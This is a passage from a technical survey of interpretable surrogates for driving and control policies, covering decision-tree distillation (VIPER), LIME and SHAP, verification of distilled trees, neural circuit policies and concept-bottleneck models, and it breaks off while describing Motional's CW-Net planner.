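The teacher drives in the first round, and the newest tree drives in every later round. The teacher labels all the states they reach. VIPER then samples a new training set from these states with probability proportional to their weights, so the frame behind the lorry appears 50 times as often as the one on the empty road. CART fits a tree to that set. After the last round, the engineer keeps the best tree.

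A small example in the paper shows how misleading plain agreement can be. An agent moves along a row of positions. The teacher walks left and, at one particular position, steps down to collect a reward of T, the number of steps. One student always goes left. For T = 30, it disagrees with the teacher on only 1 step in 30, but it misses the step down and earns nothing. Another student always goes right. It disagrees on 29 of the 30 steps, yet earns slightly less than T from a different reward at the far end.

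Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong. The teacher played from images, but the tree received a few numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball and the paddle. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes played perfectly, while the smallest perfect tree from DAgger had 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20 out of 21, the VIPER tree had 127 nodes and the DAgger tree had 3,459. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with more complicated movements, the VIPER tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the teacher's 4,189.

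Those trees vary a lot in how readable they are. For cart-pole, a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, VIPER found a tree that performs perfectly and tests a single condition. In a tree with 769 nodes, a reader can follow the path to any one decision but can't hold the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a program can trace the decisions of VIPER's deep trees but a person can't work them out unaided. Some of the size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when no tree approximates the teacher well, the distilled tree performs poorly.

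VIPER also requires an estimate of how serious each mistake would be. A deep Q-network provides this directly through its action values, and Bastani and colleagues use log-probabilities for teachers that assign a probability to each action. A network like PilotNet, trained by imitation to output a single number, provides neither action values nor probabilities. An engineer would have to estimate the seriousness of errors some other way, perhaps by trying wrong steering angles in a simulator.

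### Linear policies from a fixed set of drives

DAgger and VIPER both need a teacher they can query on new states during training, but an engineer may have only a log of old drives. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method for that case, provided the log contains the teacher's Q-values as well as its actions. The method computes the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is negative for actions worse than the teacher's usual behaviour. It then trains a linear student, which turns weighted sums of the measurements into action probabilities, to favour actions with a high advantage and to stay close to the teacher's own probabilities.

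They derive this from a lower bound on how much worse the student can do:

student's return − teacher's return ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³).

A is the average advantage of the student's actions on the teacher's states, D is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, and γ is the discount factor. The bound is very loose. For γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000, while the largest possible return, with rewards of at most 1 per step, is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing once D exceeds about 0.014. In training, Dispoto and colleagues replace the factor with an adjustable weight of 0.01 or 0.001, so the formula is better read as a reason to combine the two aims than as a guarantee of the finished student's performance.

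Their first test was a pendulum on a cart with 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect. They fitted students to 3, 5 or 10 recorded runs and repeated each experiment with six random seeds. Plain imitation came close to the teacher's performance, and adding the advantage raised the average score and made it less variable. On a mountain-car task, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, plain imitation was enough. They also distilled a trading program and could read a one-line strategy from the weights, which was to buy when buyers offered more volume at the best price than sellers did, and to sell otherwise.

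None of these tasks is a driving task. The advantage identifies the important mistakes among the recorded states but contains no information about states missing from the log. When applied to driving, this procedure could therefore also produce the lane-keeping student with no offset term.

### A car-racing game, with trees and kernel machines

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues came closer to driving in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They too began with a mountain car, whose state is a position and a velocity. The teacher was a Q-network with 1,419 parameters, and the students were trees of depth 2 to 9, fitted to 167,085 of its decisions. Ordinary trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly outperformed the teacher with 330 to 570 parameters. They also tested "soft" trees, in which every node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns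 it into a probability of branching right. The best soft tree, with depth 5 and 190 parameters, came close to the teacher. Deeper soft trees agreed less with the teacher.

Dahlin and colleagues also compared two measures of fidelity. One was the percentage of states, on a 100 by 100 grid, in which student and teacher chose the same action. The other was the difference between the total rewards the two earned from the same starting points. The percentage better predicted how well the student did the task.

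The second test was CarRacing, a game seen from above, in which the controller receives a 96 by 96 pixel image and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, acceleration and braking. The teacher had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For a single track, the training data came from 10 laps, or between 2,310 and 3,320 frames. Trees of depth 16 or more agreed with the teacher almost perfectly and drove as well as it did. For a teacher trained on three tracks, the trees needed depth 20 and reached more than 99% agreement. Kernel machines, which compare each new image with stored training images and weigh the actions attached to them, agreed with the teacher on every validation frame if the penalty for training errors was high enough. Kernel machines with about 60% agreement could hardly drive.

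These numbers look much better than the results for shallow copies of image classifiers, but the test was also much easier. The car started every lap from the same point. Dahlin and colleagues split the frames at random into training and validation sets, so most validation frames had a nearly identical training frame, recorded a moment earlier or later. A student could have scored well by memorising the lap. They also did not use DAgger or test the students on new tracks. The students' readability is doubtful too. An ordinary tree on raw images makes up to 20 successive tests, each checking whether one particular pixel is brighter than some value. Across the three tracks, the kernel machine that stored the fewest frames still stored more than 1,000.

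### A gear-shift policy as a 30-entry table

The most readable result comes from *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to decide when an automatic transmission should change gear. The team, which included two people from Bosch, wanted a look-up table because carmakers' engineers already use such tables and know how to check them. ISO 26262, the safety standard for car software, makes no provision for machine learning.

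The controller receives three measurements: vehicle speed, engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. Laflamme and colleagues trained 34 neural policies in a simulator, with a reward for saving fuel and for following a prescribed speed curve. With so few inputs they didn't have to rely on the states a policy happened to visit. They divided each measurement into 100 values, queried the network at all million combinations, and fitted trees of increasing depth. To turn a tree into a table, they collected every threshold the tree uses and made one entry for each combination of intervals. If measurement i has Nᵢ thresholds, the table has

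(N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × (N₃ + 1)

entries. One depth-3 tree had two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30.

| Policy on the training cycle | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Speed-following faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Depth-3 tree | 40.88 | 0 |
| Standard shifting map | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree beat the standard map on both counts, but it kept only 27% of the network's gain in fuel economy. Laflamme and colleagues chose it because it was the smallest tree that outperformed the map. Across all the policies, trees needed a depth of about 9 to match their networks reliably. On driving cycles not used in training, depth-3 trees generally had lower and more variable fuel economy, while depth-6 trees behaved much like the networks.

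Reading the table quickly exposed a mistake. One entry selects 5th gear at more than 39.54 km/h when the engine is turning fast and the pedal is less than half pressed, although the neighbouring entries select 8th. Changing down in that situation makes little sense to an experienced driver, and an engineer could correct the entry by hand and rerun the test. But the neural network had stayed in 8th gear when this situation came up in the simulation, so the mistake was in the tree. An engineer who read the table to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network changes down here.

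### Explaining one decision at a time

All these students try to cover the whole policy. A local surrogate covers one state and its surroundings, so it can be much simpler. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a state x₀, queries the network on each, and fits a linear model g to the answers. The fit minimises

Σ w(x) (f(x) − g(x))²,

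where f is the network and the weight w(x) shrinks as x moves away from x₀. The coefficients of g show how strongly each input affects the decision near x₀.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a network's decision among its inputs. It starts from the network's average output over some reference data and fixes the inputs one at a time at their actual values. An input's contribution is the change in output from fixing it, averaged over all possible orders. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the actual output and the average output. A controller with four inputs has 24 possible orders, but with hundreds of inputs there are too many to try, so programs have to estimate the contributions.

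Suppose a controller brakes with strength max(0, 0.1 × (30 − d)), where d is the distance in metres to the car in front. At 50 metres the strength is zero, and changing d by a few metres doesn't alter it. LIME therefore gives distance a coefficient of zero, and a reader might conclude that the controller ignores the car ahead. But if the gap closes at 10 metres per second, the controller starts to brake two seconds later, and the coefficient becomes −0.1. Both explanations are correct for the states where they were made. Widening the neighbourhood doesn't help, because fitting one slope to altered copies on both sides of 30 metres gives a compromise that is wrong on both sides. For the same state at 50 metres, and an average braking strength of 0.2, SHAP would credit distance with −0.2. This value explains why the controller brakes less than usual, rather than how it responds to small changes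 in distance, and it changes if the reference data contain more traffic.

A car passes through many states in a few seconds, so an explanation of one frame may not hold for the next. An engineer can check by computing a new explanation, or by comparing the linear model's predictions with the network's outputs over the following frames until they diverge.

Laflamme and colleagues describe SHAP as the more reliable of the two methods, citing work by its developers. They also point out that neither method produces a controller that could replace the network. They computed SHAP values for their depth-3 tree and found that high speed and light pedal use favour high gears, as one would expect. This trend does not reveal the odd entry for 5th gear, which is easy to see in the table.

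### What a proof about a surrogate covers

A computer can also check a small tree's output for every state it might be given, which was Bastani and colleagues' main reason for building VIPER. The tree divides the possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each. If the system's motion is also linear within each piece, an engineer can write "the system starts safely and later fails" as a long combination of linear inequalities. A program called a solver then either finds a starting state that satisfies the combination, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

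Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check a decision tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall. The tree had 31 nodes and appeared to play perfectly, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. They added one condition at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

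They also measured how far the inputs could shift before the chosen action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network trained for the comparison, a specialised verification program took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth.

Such proofs depend on the model of the system. For the cart-pole, the safety proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The proofs also apply only to the tree. The missed ball in simplified Pong was not a failure of the original network, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether that network has other failures.

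Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to apply conclusions about decision trees to the networks the trees imitate. The networks steer groups of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages. Trees fitted to the raw observations agreed with the networks on 78.2% of decisions, and trees fitted to 50 specially designed features agreed on 97.9%. At depth 15, each tree had about 1,800 questions, so it needs to be checked by computer. Model checking gave a collision probability of 0.3%, below the 1% limit, and 16 of 18 required properties held. When Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in simulation, the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

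That evidence is good, but it comes from sampling. An agreement of 97.9% still leaves about four disagreements per drone in a run of 200 steps. If these occurred independently, a drone's tree and network would agree throughout only about 1.4% of runs. Any of these disagreements could lead to a collision, and random simulations can easily miss a rare one.

A proof about the student would also cover the teacher if the difference between them had a known limit. Suppose the lane-keeping student, without its bias, drives a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase, and the teacher's steering never differs from the student's by more than 0.02 radians in any state the car can reach. The teacher then steers like the student with a disturbance of at most 0.02 radians added. With these gains the car returns to the centre without overshooting, and for small angles such a disturbance never moves a car that starts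 at the centre more than 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 metres away from it. In a lane with more room than that, the teacher is safe too. The argument needs a limit on the largest difference, because a teacher that matches the student on 99.9% of frames and swerves on the rest has a small average difference but can still leave the road.

For a network that steers from camera images, establishing that limit means checking every image the camera could deliver at every position in the lane, in all weather and with all shadows, which is the kind of verification problem the student was supposed to avoid. The alternative is to let the verified student drive, so that the proof covers the model in control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* suggests that cars could use a neural network for perception and a distilled tree as a safety layer for path planning. A proof about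 that tree would assume that the positions and speeds it receives are correct, but these would come from an unverified deep network.

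## Small control heads on deep vision layers

Some designers build a controller from the start with deep layers for vision and a small network for control. They keep a convolutional encoder that outputs a few dozen features and replace the large fully connected head with a network small enough to examine neuron by neuron.

A prominent example is the neural circuit policy (NCP). In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) describe a head in which 19 neurons connect 32 features to a steering command through 253 synapses, or weighted connections. Yuan (2020), in a news report on the work, says this head is 970 times sparser than that of the competing LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent network whose units carry activity over from one frame to the next.

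The NCP is also recurrent, whereas PilotNet steers from the latest frame alone. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, the thesis behind the paper, argues that a memory of earlier frames lets a controller cope with a briefly corrupted image. But he thinks a long memory can do harm, because people following a lane don't need to recall the road from more than a few seconds ago, and an LSTM, built to retain information for a long time, may learn accidental links between events far apart in the training drives. Hasani trained the recurrent networks on clips of 16 frames, about half a second of driving.

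### The wiring

The NCP is loosely based on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, borrowing its sequence of layers but not its actual connections. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, 2018) had already claimed that small circuits of this kind could perform as well as deep networks and stay interpretable at the level of single cells.

Sensory neurons hold the 32 features and pass them to interneurons. The interneurons feed command neurons, which feed a motor neuron whose activity gives the steering command. The count of 19 neurons excludes the sensory neurons. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024), which reused the design, lists 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron.

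A program draws the connections at random within fixed rules. It links each sensory neuron to a set number of interneurons, then gives any interneuron still without an input as many connections as the average interneuron has. It does the same between interneurons and command neurons. It then adds a set number of random connections among the command neurons, creating loops, and links the motor neuron to some of the command neurons. Each connection is equally likely to start out positive or negative. The finished diagram fits on one page, but a neuron's position in it shows only its layer, because what the neuron does is learned in training.

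### A neuron with a variable time constant

Each neuron has an activity x that changes continuously according to

dx/dt = g(e − x) + Σⱼ gⱼoⱼ(eⱼ − x).

The first term pulls x back to a resting value e with strength g. Each synapse j pulls x towards its own target eⱼ with a strength of up to gⱼ. The factor oⱼ is how far the synapse is open. It depends on the activity yⱼ of the input neuron or feature: oⱼ = σ(aⱼyⱼ + bⱼ), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

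If G = g + Σⱼ gⱼoⱼ is the total strength of all the pulls, the equation becomes

dx/dt = G(x* − x), with x* = (ge + Σⱼ gⱼoⱼeⱼ)/G.

So x moves towards x*, a weighted average of the targets. If the inputs stay constant, it covers about 63% of the distance in a time 1/G, which is the neuron's time constant. For example, a neuron might have g = 1 and e = 0, and one synapse with gⱼ = 4 and eⱼ = 1. When the synapse is closed, x moves towards 0 with a time constant of 1. When it is fully open, x moves towards 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2. Hasani calls these "liquid time-constant" neurons because their inputs change the time constant as well as x*. In the simpler recurrent neurons that Farsang and colleagues used for comparison, G depends only on fixed weights.

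A program in the car advances the equation in six small steps per camera frame. Each step sets x to a weighted average of its old value, its resting value and the synapses' targets, so x stays within the range of those values. Hasani had to clip the internal values of the LSTM and the simpler recurrent network to stop them from growing without limit on long drives.

Farsang and colleagues' version has 444 synapses and 1,833 parameters, which works out to four parameters per synapse and three per neuron. By the same count, a version with 253 synapses would need 1,069 parameters, about a fifth of the number of weights in the five-unit ALVINN.

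### Driving tests

Lechner and colleagues first ran an open-loop test on about five hours of recorded driving. They split the recordings into ten segments and tested on each one after training on the other nine. *Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results. The test error was 3.22 for the NCP, 3.17 for a 64-unit LSTM and 4.28 for a convolutional network with no memory. It was 5.19 for an NCP with completely random wiring and 5.18 for a fully connected one. These two networks also had far higher training errors, so the layered wiring probably made training easier. But all these test errors had spreads of about 4 to 5, too large to rank the NCP against the LSTM.

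The closed-loop test used a real car on a private track, with increasingly strong random noise added to the camera images. Lechner and colleagues report that the LSTM, which had performed best in the open-loop test, failed to drive properly under this noise. They present the NCP as more robust than much larger networks.

Farsang and colleagues repeated the comparison in a simulator that generates new camera views from real recordings. They counted a crash whenever the car left the road, in 125 runs per network, season and noise level. Without noise, four of their five networks never crashed, and the fifth, 64 simple neurons connected all to all, crashed in 2% of winter runs. Moderate noise (variance 0.1) again affected only that network. The others began to crash when the variance doubled:

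| Head | Parameters | Crashes, summer | Crashes, winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 liquid neurons, NCP wiring | 1,833 | 11% | 1% |
| 19 liquid neurons, all-to-all | 6,365 | 18% | 2% |
| 19 simple neurons, NCP wiring | 482 | 20% | 8% |
| 64 simple neurons, NCP wiring | 1,828 | 5% | 3% |
| 64 simple neurons, all-to-all | 8,320 | 68% | 25% |

Farsang and colleagues conclude that both the wiring and the liquid neurons help. The evidence for the wiring is stronger, at least with simple neurons, where it cut the summer crash rate from 68% to 5%. Liquid neurons did better than the same number of simple neurons, but when the parameter counts were roughly equal, the simple neurons crashed less in summer and slightly more in winter. The summer difference is about 14 crashes against 6, and 125 runs are too few to establish it firmly.

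The network that crashed most also had some of the smoothest steering in the noise-free runs, so smooth steering is poor evidence of safe driving.

### A substitute for the large head

Engineers trained the NCP and its encoder together on recordings of human steering. They did not use a large head as a teacher in any of these experiments, so the NCP replaces a large head rather than describing one.

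Findings about the NCP's encoder don't apply to other controllers. Farsang and colleagues gave all five networks the same convolutional layers, trained each with its own head, and compared their saliency maps. The encoders trained with NCP wiring relied mainly on the road and its edges, while those trained with all-to-all heads also relied on areas beside the road.

To describe an existing controller, an engineer could instead freeze its encoder, record the features it sends to the old head and the steering that comes out, and fit a small recurrent network to those pairs. She could then measure the network's fidelity to the old head. The NCP experiments omit this step because the small head does the driving itself. That still leaves the question of how much an engineer learns by studying the small head.

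### Do single neurons have single jobs?

AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani's strong claim that in the NCP "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The 2020 team recorded each neuron's activity during a drive and used it to colour a map of the route, so that a viewer could see whether a neuron became active in places such as left bends or straights. According to Bairouk and colleagues, a further analysis of the main patterns in this activity showed neurons specialising in tasks such as driving straight or turning.

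Farsang and colleagues quantified the maps by computing the correlation between each neuron's activity and the curvature of the road, then averaging the absolute values over the network. The 19-neuron NCP scored 0.66 in summer, as did the same liquid neurons connected all to all. The 64 simple neurons connected all to all scored 0.40. They treat a high score as a sign of interpretability.

That reading is doubtful. The network outputs the road's curvature, so any neuron that contributes much to the output will tend to follow curvature. If most of the 19 neurons follow it closely, they probably share much of the same signal, which makes it harder to give each one a distinct role. Correlation also can't show that a neuron affects the steering. To test that, an engineer would have to hold the neuron at its average value while the car drives and see whether the driving changes in the situations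 the map predicts.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, designed a measure that does penalise shared roles. They let a trained policy drive and recorded each neuron's activity along with the car's state, mainly its distance from the lane centre and its heading error. They then fitted a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activity from the car's state. Each path through the tree describes a condition, such as "right of the centre and pointing further right". Each tree is a surrogate for a single neuron, whereas VIPER's trees were surrogates for a whole policy. A second model infers the most likely path from a neuron's activity, so that a car on the road could report the condition even though its exact state may be unknown.

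The main score is the mutual information gap. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that one quantity reveals about another. For each condition, Wang and colleagues take the mutual information between the condition and its most informative neuron, then subtract that of the next most informative neuron, with a correction for conditions that overlap. They divide the result by the condition's entropy, which is the most that anything could reveal about it, and average over all conditions. Suppose the car is right of centre half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. If one neuron reveals 0.7 bits and the runner-up 0.3, the gap is 0.4. If both reveal 0.7, the gap is zero, because no single neuron is more informative about the condition than the rest.

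Six kinds of small head were trained on about 200,000 pairs of images and driving commands. The NCP had the largest gap, at 0.39, followed by the LSTM at 0.20. An ordinary fully connected head had a gap of 0.14. One NCP neuron responded in finer steps when the car was to the right of the lane centre.

So single neurons were easier to match to single conditions in the NCP than in its rivals. But 0.39 is still far below 1, and the paper reports the spread over repeated training runs for two simpler tasks but not for driving. Wang and colleagues also counted the paths per tree, the tests per path and the new terms a reader has to learn, because an earlier study with human participants had linked such counts to reading time. A GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) did slightly better than the NCP on all three counts.

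As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the method can only find conditions based on measurements the researchers chose in advance. If a neuron responded to a shadow along the right edge of the road, the method would produce a tree based on lateral position, because shadows are not among the measurements. The trees also treat each moment separately, although the neurons' activity depends on earlier inputs.

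### Thirty-two unnamed inputs

Even if all 19 neurons had clear jobs, the wiring wouldn't show what the head's input features respond to. An engineer investigating a swerve could trace the steering from the motor neuron back through a command neuron and two interneurons to, say, features 7 and 21, but no further. If the encoder had learned to rely on bent utility poles, the head would still look sensible, because it would be responding correctly to a bad feature.

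As in PilotNet, the encoder may also compute part of the steering. One of its 32 features could already be close to the required steering angle. The 19 neurons would then mostly smooth that feature over time, and their activity would still follow the bends in the road. An engineer could check for this by fitting a linear model that predicts the steering from the 32 features.

A driving controller can be unreadable even when its head is small, as two networks show. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car whose encoder reduces each image to 96 numbers, which a two-layer head combines with a route command. The last convolution has 55,296 of the network's 94,882 parameters. The policy in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses no camera and has a linear head, so its weights show how strongly each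 of the head's 256 inputs favours each action. But those inputs come from an LSTM and several layers below it, in a network of about 650,000 parameters, and have no named meanings.

### Displaying the inputs with a variational autoencoder

Bairouk and colleagues tried to make the 32 inputs visible. They replaced the convolutional encoder with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each of 32 features. The decoder redraws the image from these features, and a 19-neuron NCP uses them to steer. Training minimises a weighted sum of the image reconstruction error, the steering error, and a penalty that keeps the features close to a standard normal distribution.

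To find out what a feature stands for, their program separately raises and lowers it by two standard deviations and has the decoder draw both versions. It subtracts one picture from the other and keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest values. A separate network that labels objects in images then identifies what those pixels show, such as road or vehicle. In the published examples, changing some features altered the edges of the road, and changing others altered the outlines of cars.

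The program also passes the altered features to the NCP. If the steering is y₀ normally, y₊ with the feature raised and y₋ with it lowered, the feature's impact score is

(|y₊ − y₀| + |y₋ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₋|) / 3.

This intervenes on an internal value, so it is better evidence about the steering than any of the correlations above. Scores stayed between 0 and 0.5 in the tenth of frames where the steering was most accurate, but ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 in the least accurate tenth, where one feature varied particularly widely. Bairouk and colleagues suggest using high scores to pick out difficult images for further training.

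The size of the change is a problem, though, because it depends on the standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the encoder is about the feature in that particular image. If a feature varies from −2 to 2 over a drive but has a standard deviation of 0.05 in one image, it is moved by only 0.1 each way, and its score may be low even if the steering depends on it heavily. The pictures can also mislead, because the decoder could leave out information that a feature carries and the NCP uses. The reconstruction error is summed over all pixels, so drawing a distant lane marking correctly reduces it only slightly.

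With the readable inputs, the test error was 4.67, compared with 3.22 for the NCP with a convolutional encoder. An LSTM head on the variational autoencoder did about as badly, at 4.70, so the extra error probably comes from the encoder and not from the small head. Bairouk and colleagues describe the lower accuracy as a trade-off for interpretability. They tested only on recordings, and the LSTM's failure on the noisy track shows that such tests can be a poor guide to driving.

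### A head with a few discrete states

Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller*, chose a different kind of small head. Theirs is an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states, except that here it holds a probability for each state. At every step the encoder's features determine the chances of moving from one state to another. The resulting probabilities set two numbers, α and β, in a rule for the car's acceleration:

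acceleration = α(β(goal − position) − velocity).

The goal is a point moving along the centre of the lane. The rule behaves like a damped spring, and for fixed positive α and β it always settles at the goal if the goal is fixed. The network can therefore set how aggressively the car follows the goal, but it can't produce an arbitrary swerve.

In one recorded drive through a roundabout, the saliency maps for the automaton's states first mark the road boundaries, then partly shift to other vehicles as they cut in, then return to the boundaries. A person can follow a handful of probabilities over time more easily than 19 continuous activities. But the states have no names either, so the reader has to work out their meanings from the maps. The encoder also had an easier task than a camera-based one, because its input was a map-like overhead view with lanes and vehicles already coloured by type.

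With both Li and colleagues' automaton and the NCP, researchers have to work out what the features mean after training. The alternative is to train the encoder to output concepts that people have already named.

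## Inserting named concepts before the planner's decision

A concept is a feature with a name people use, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". A concept bottleneck model computes a list of concepts from its input and then makes its decision from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an ordinary deep network into such a model by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match labels supplied by people.

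The part of the network up to that layer is g, and the rest is f. For an input x, the concept values are ĉ = g(x) and the decision is f(ĉ). In a car, g might turn a camera image into values for "stopped vehicle ahead", "red light" and "cyclist nearby", and f might turn those into a braking force. Since f has only a few inputs, it can be as simple as a linear model.

An engineer can also change a concept value by hand and let f recompute the decision. If she lowers "stopped vehicle ahead" from 0.9 to 0 and the braking disappears, the braking depended on that value. This works only if f receives no information from the image except through the concept values. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes the model's value for the concept, not the concept in the real world. They also warn that edits can't be expected to give meaningful results when the model predicts the concepts poorly,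 because the units may then not match their names.

There are three ways to train such a model. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's outputs. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise the sum, over all training examples, of

decision error + λ × concept error,

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Koh and colleagues tried all three on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs, and on telling apart 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

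| Training | X-ray grading error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it raised the error on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Koh and colleagues measured the ordinary network's concept error with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. The probe made almost three times as many mistakes as the bottleneck models, so concepts can be hard to recover from a network that wasn't trained to predict them.

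### Concept leakage

A concept unit can carry information that its name doesn't mention. This is called concept leakage, and it depends on whether f receives hard concepts (yes-or-no values) or soft concepts (probabilities or raw scores). *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to soft concepts and describes a demonstration with handwritten digits, in which the model has only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". With hard values, a 7 and an 8 are indistinguishable because the answer to both concepts is no. With soft values, the 8 might score 0.06 on "this is a 3" because its shape is similar, and the 7 only 0.01. The next stage can learn to use this small difference to tell them apart, although neither concept is about 7s or 8s.

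*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the soft concepts ĉ add about the output y once the hard concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is the remaining uncertainty about y, in bits. Suppose the hard concept is "stopped vehicle ahead" in a thousand frames, and the car brakes in half of them. The hard value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the car brakes. If the car brakes whenever the soft value is above 0.8 and never when it is between 0.5 and 0.8, the soft value removes all the uncertainty, and the leakage in those frames is 1 bit. Leakage isn't always a problem, since a higher probability may simply mean that the vehicle is easier to see. But it may also mean that the road is wet or that the car is near a junction, and someone reading the label can't tell which.

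Joint training directly encourages leakage, because any useful information that g encodes in a concept unit lowers the decision error. The joint bird model had the lowest species error and the lowest concept error of the three bottleneck models. Good concept scores therefore don't rule out leakage, since a unit can match its label and still carry extra information in its exact value.

Hard concepts stop this kind of leakage but discard real uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". They also prevent the model from responding to anything missing from the concept list, such as road works, unless a listed concept happens to change with it. A leaky model may slow down correctly for the road works but give the wrong reason. For a car on the road, the leaky model is plainly preferable, so an engineer may not want to remove all leakage even if she can.

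### Prototype-wrapper networks

Koh and colleagues' method retrains most of the network, whereas a prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net) replaces only the last layer of a trained controller. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced PW-Nets for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A PW-Net explains a decision by comparing the current situation to an example, as in "I am turning left because this looks like that earlier left bend".

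Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, set out the arithmetic. The original controller encodes the situation as a list of numbers z and computes its actions as Wz + b. The wrapper keeps the encoder and stores a few example situations, called prototypes, for each action. The score for an action is a weighted sum of its similarities to the current situation, with weights that people set by hand. If d is the distance between the encoded situation and a prototype, the similarity is

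log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.00001, the similarity is about 11.5 for an exact match, 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 10. Only close matches have much influence.

In the CarRacing game, the original controller scored 219.6 and a PW-Net with hand-picked prototypes scored 220.7. When the network had to learn its own prototypes while learning to drive, the score fell to −10.2. The choice of prototypes clearly matters, and it takes expertise. For a simulated humanoid with 17 continuous controls, picking them by hand is impractical. Vamshi and Yang's program automatically picks one recorded situation per action. It scored 220.9 in CarRacing, though people rated the hand-picked examples as slightly more representative for every action except accelerating. In their study with two groups of 25 people, the group that saw the prototypes anticipated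 failures on unfamiliar roads better than the group that got no explanation.

Examples are easy to understand, but they have a weakness similar to leakage. The method measures distance between encodings, and two images of left bends may have similar encodings because of the bend, the colour of the grass or the car's speed. The reader sees the matching image and has to guess why it matched.

### A planner that scores candidate trajectories

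The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) applies the wrapper idea to a real car, using named concepts instead of examples. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues), and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026. The figures below are from the preprint unless the text names a later account.

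Motional's planner doesn't work from camera images. A separate perception system first produces a scene description s, which lists the car, the other road users, the map and the route. The planner then takes four steps:

1. A scene encoder H turns s into a list of numbers h.
2. A trajectory generator G proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A second encoder E combines the scene with each candidate, giving an embedding (another list of numbers) zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
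4. A reward layer R turns each embedding into a single score, rᵢ = R(zᵢ).

The car follows the candidate trajectory with the highest score. A trajectory is meant to score highly when it resembles what a person would do in the same situation. The engineers trained the planner on 80 hours of expert human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour.

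A log of the scores shows which candidates lost and by how much, but it doesn't explain the ranking, because zᵢ is a list of unnamed numbers.

### Replacing the reward layer

CW-Net removes R and puts two new parts in its place, a concept classifier C and a new reward layer R′:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ).

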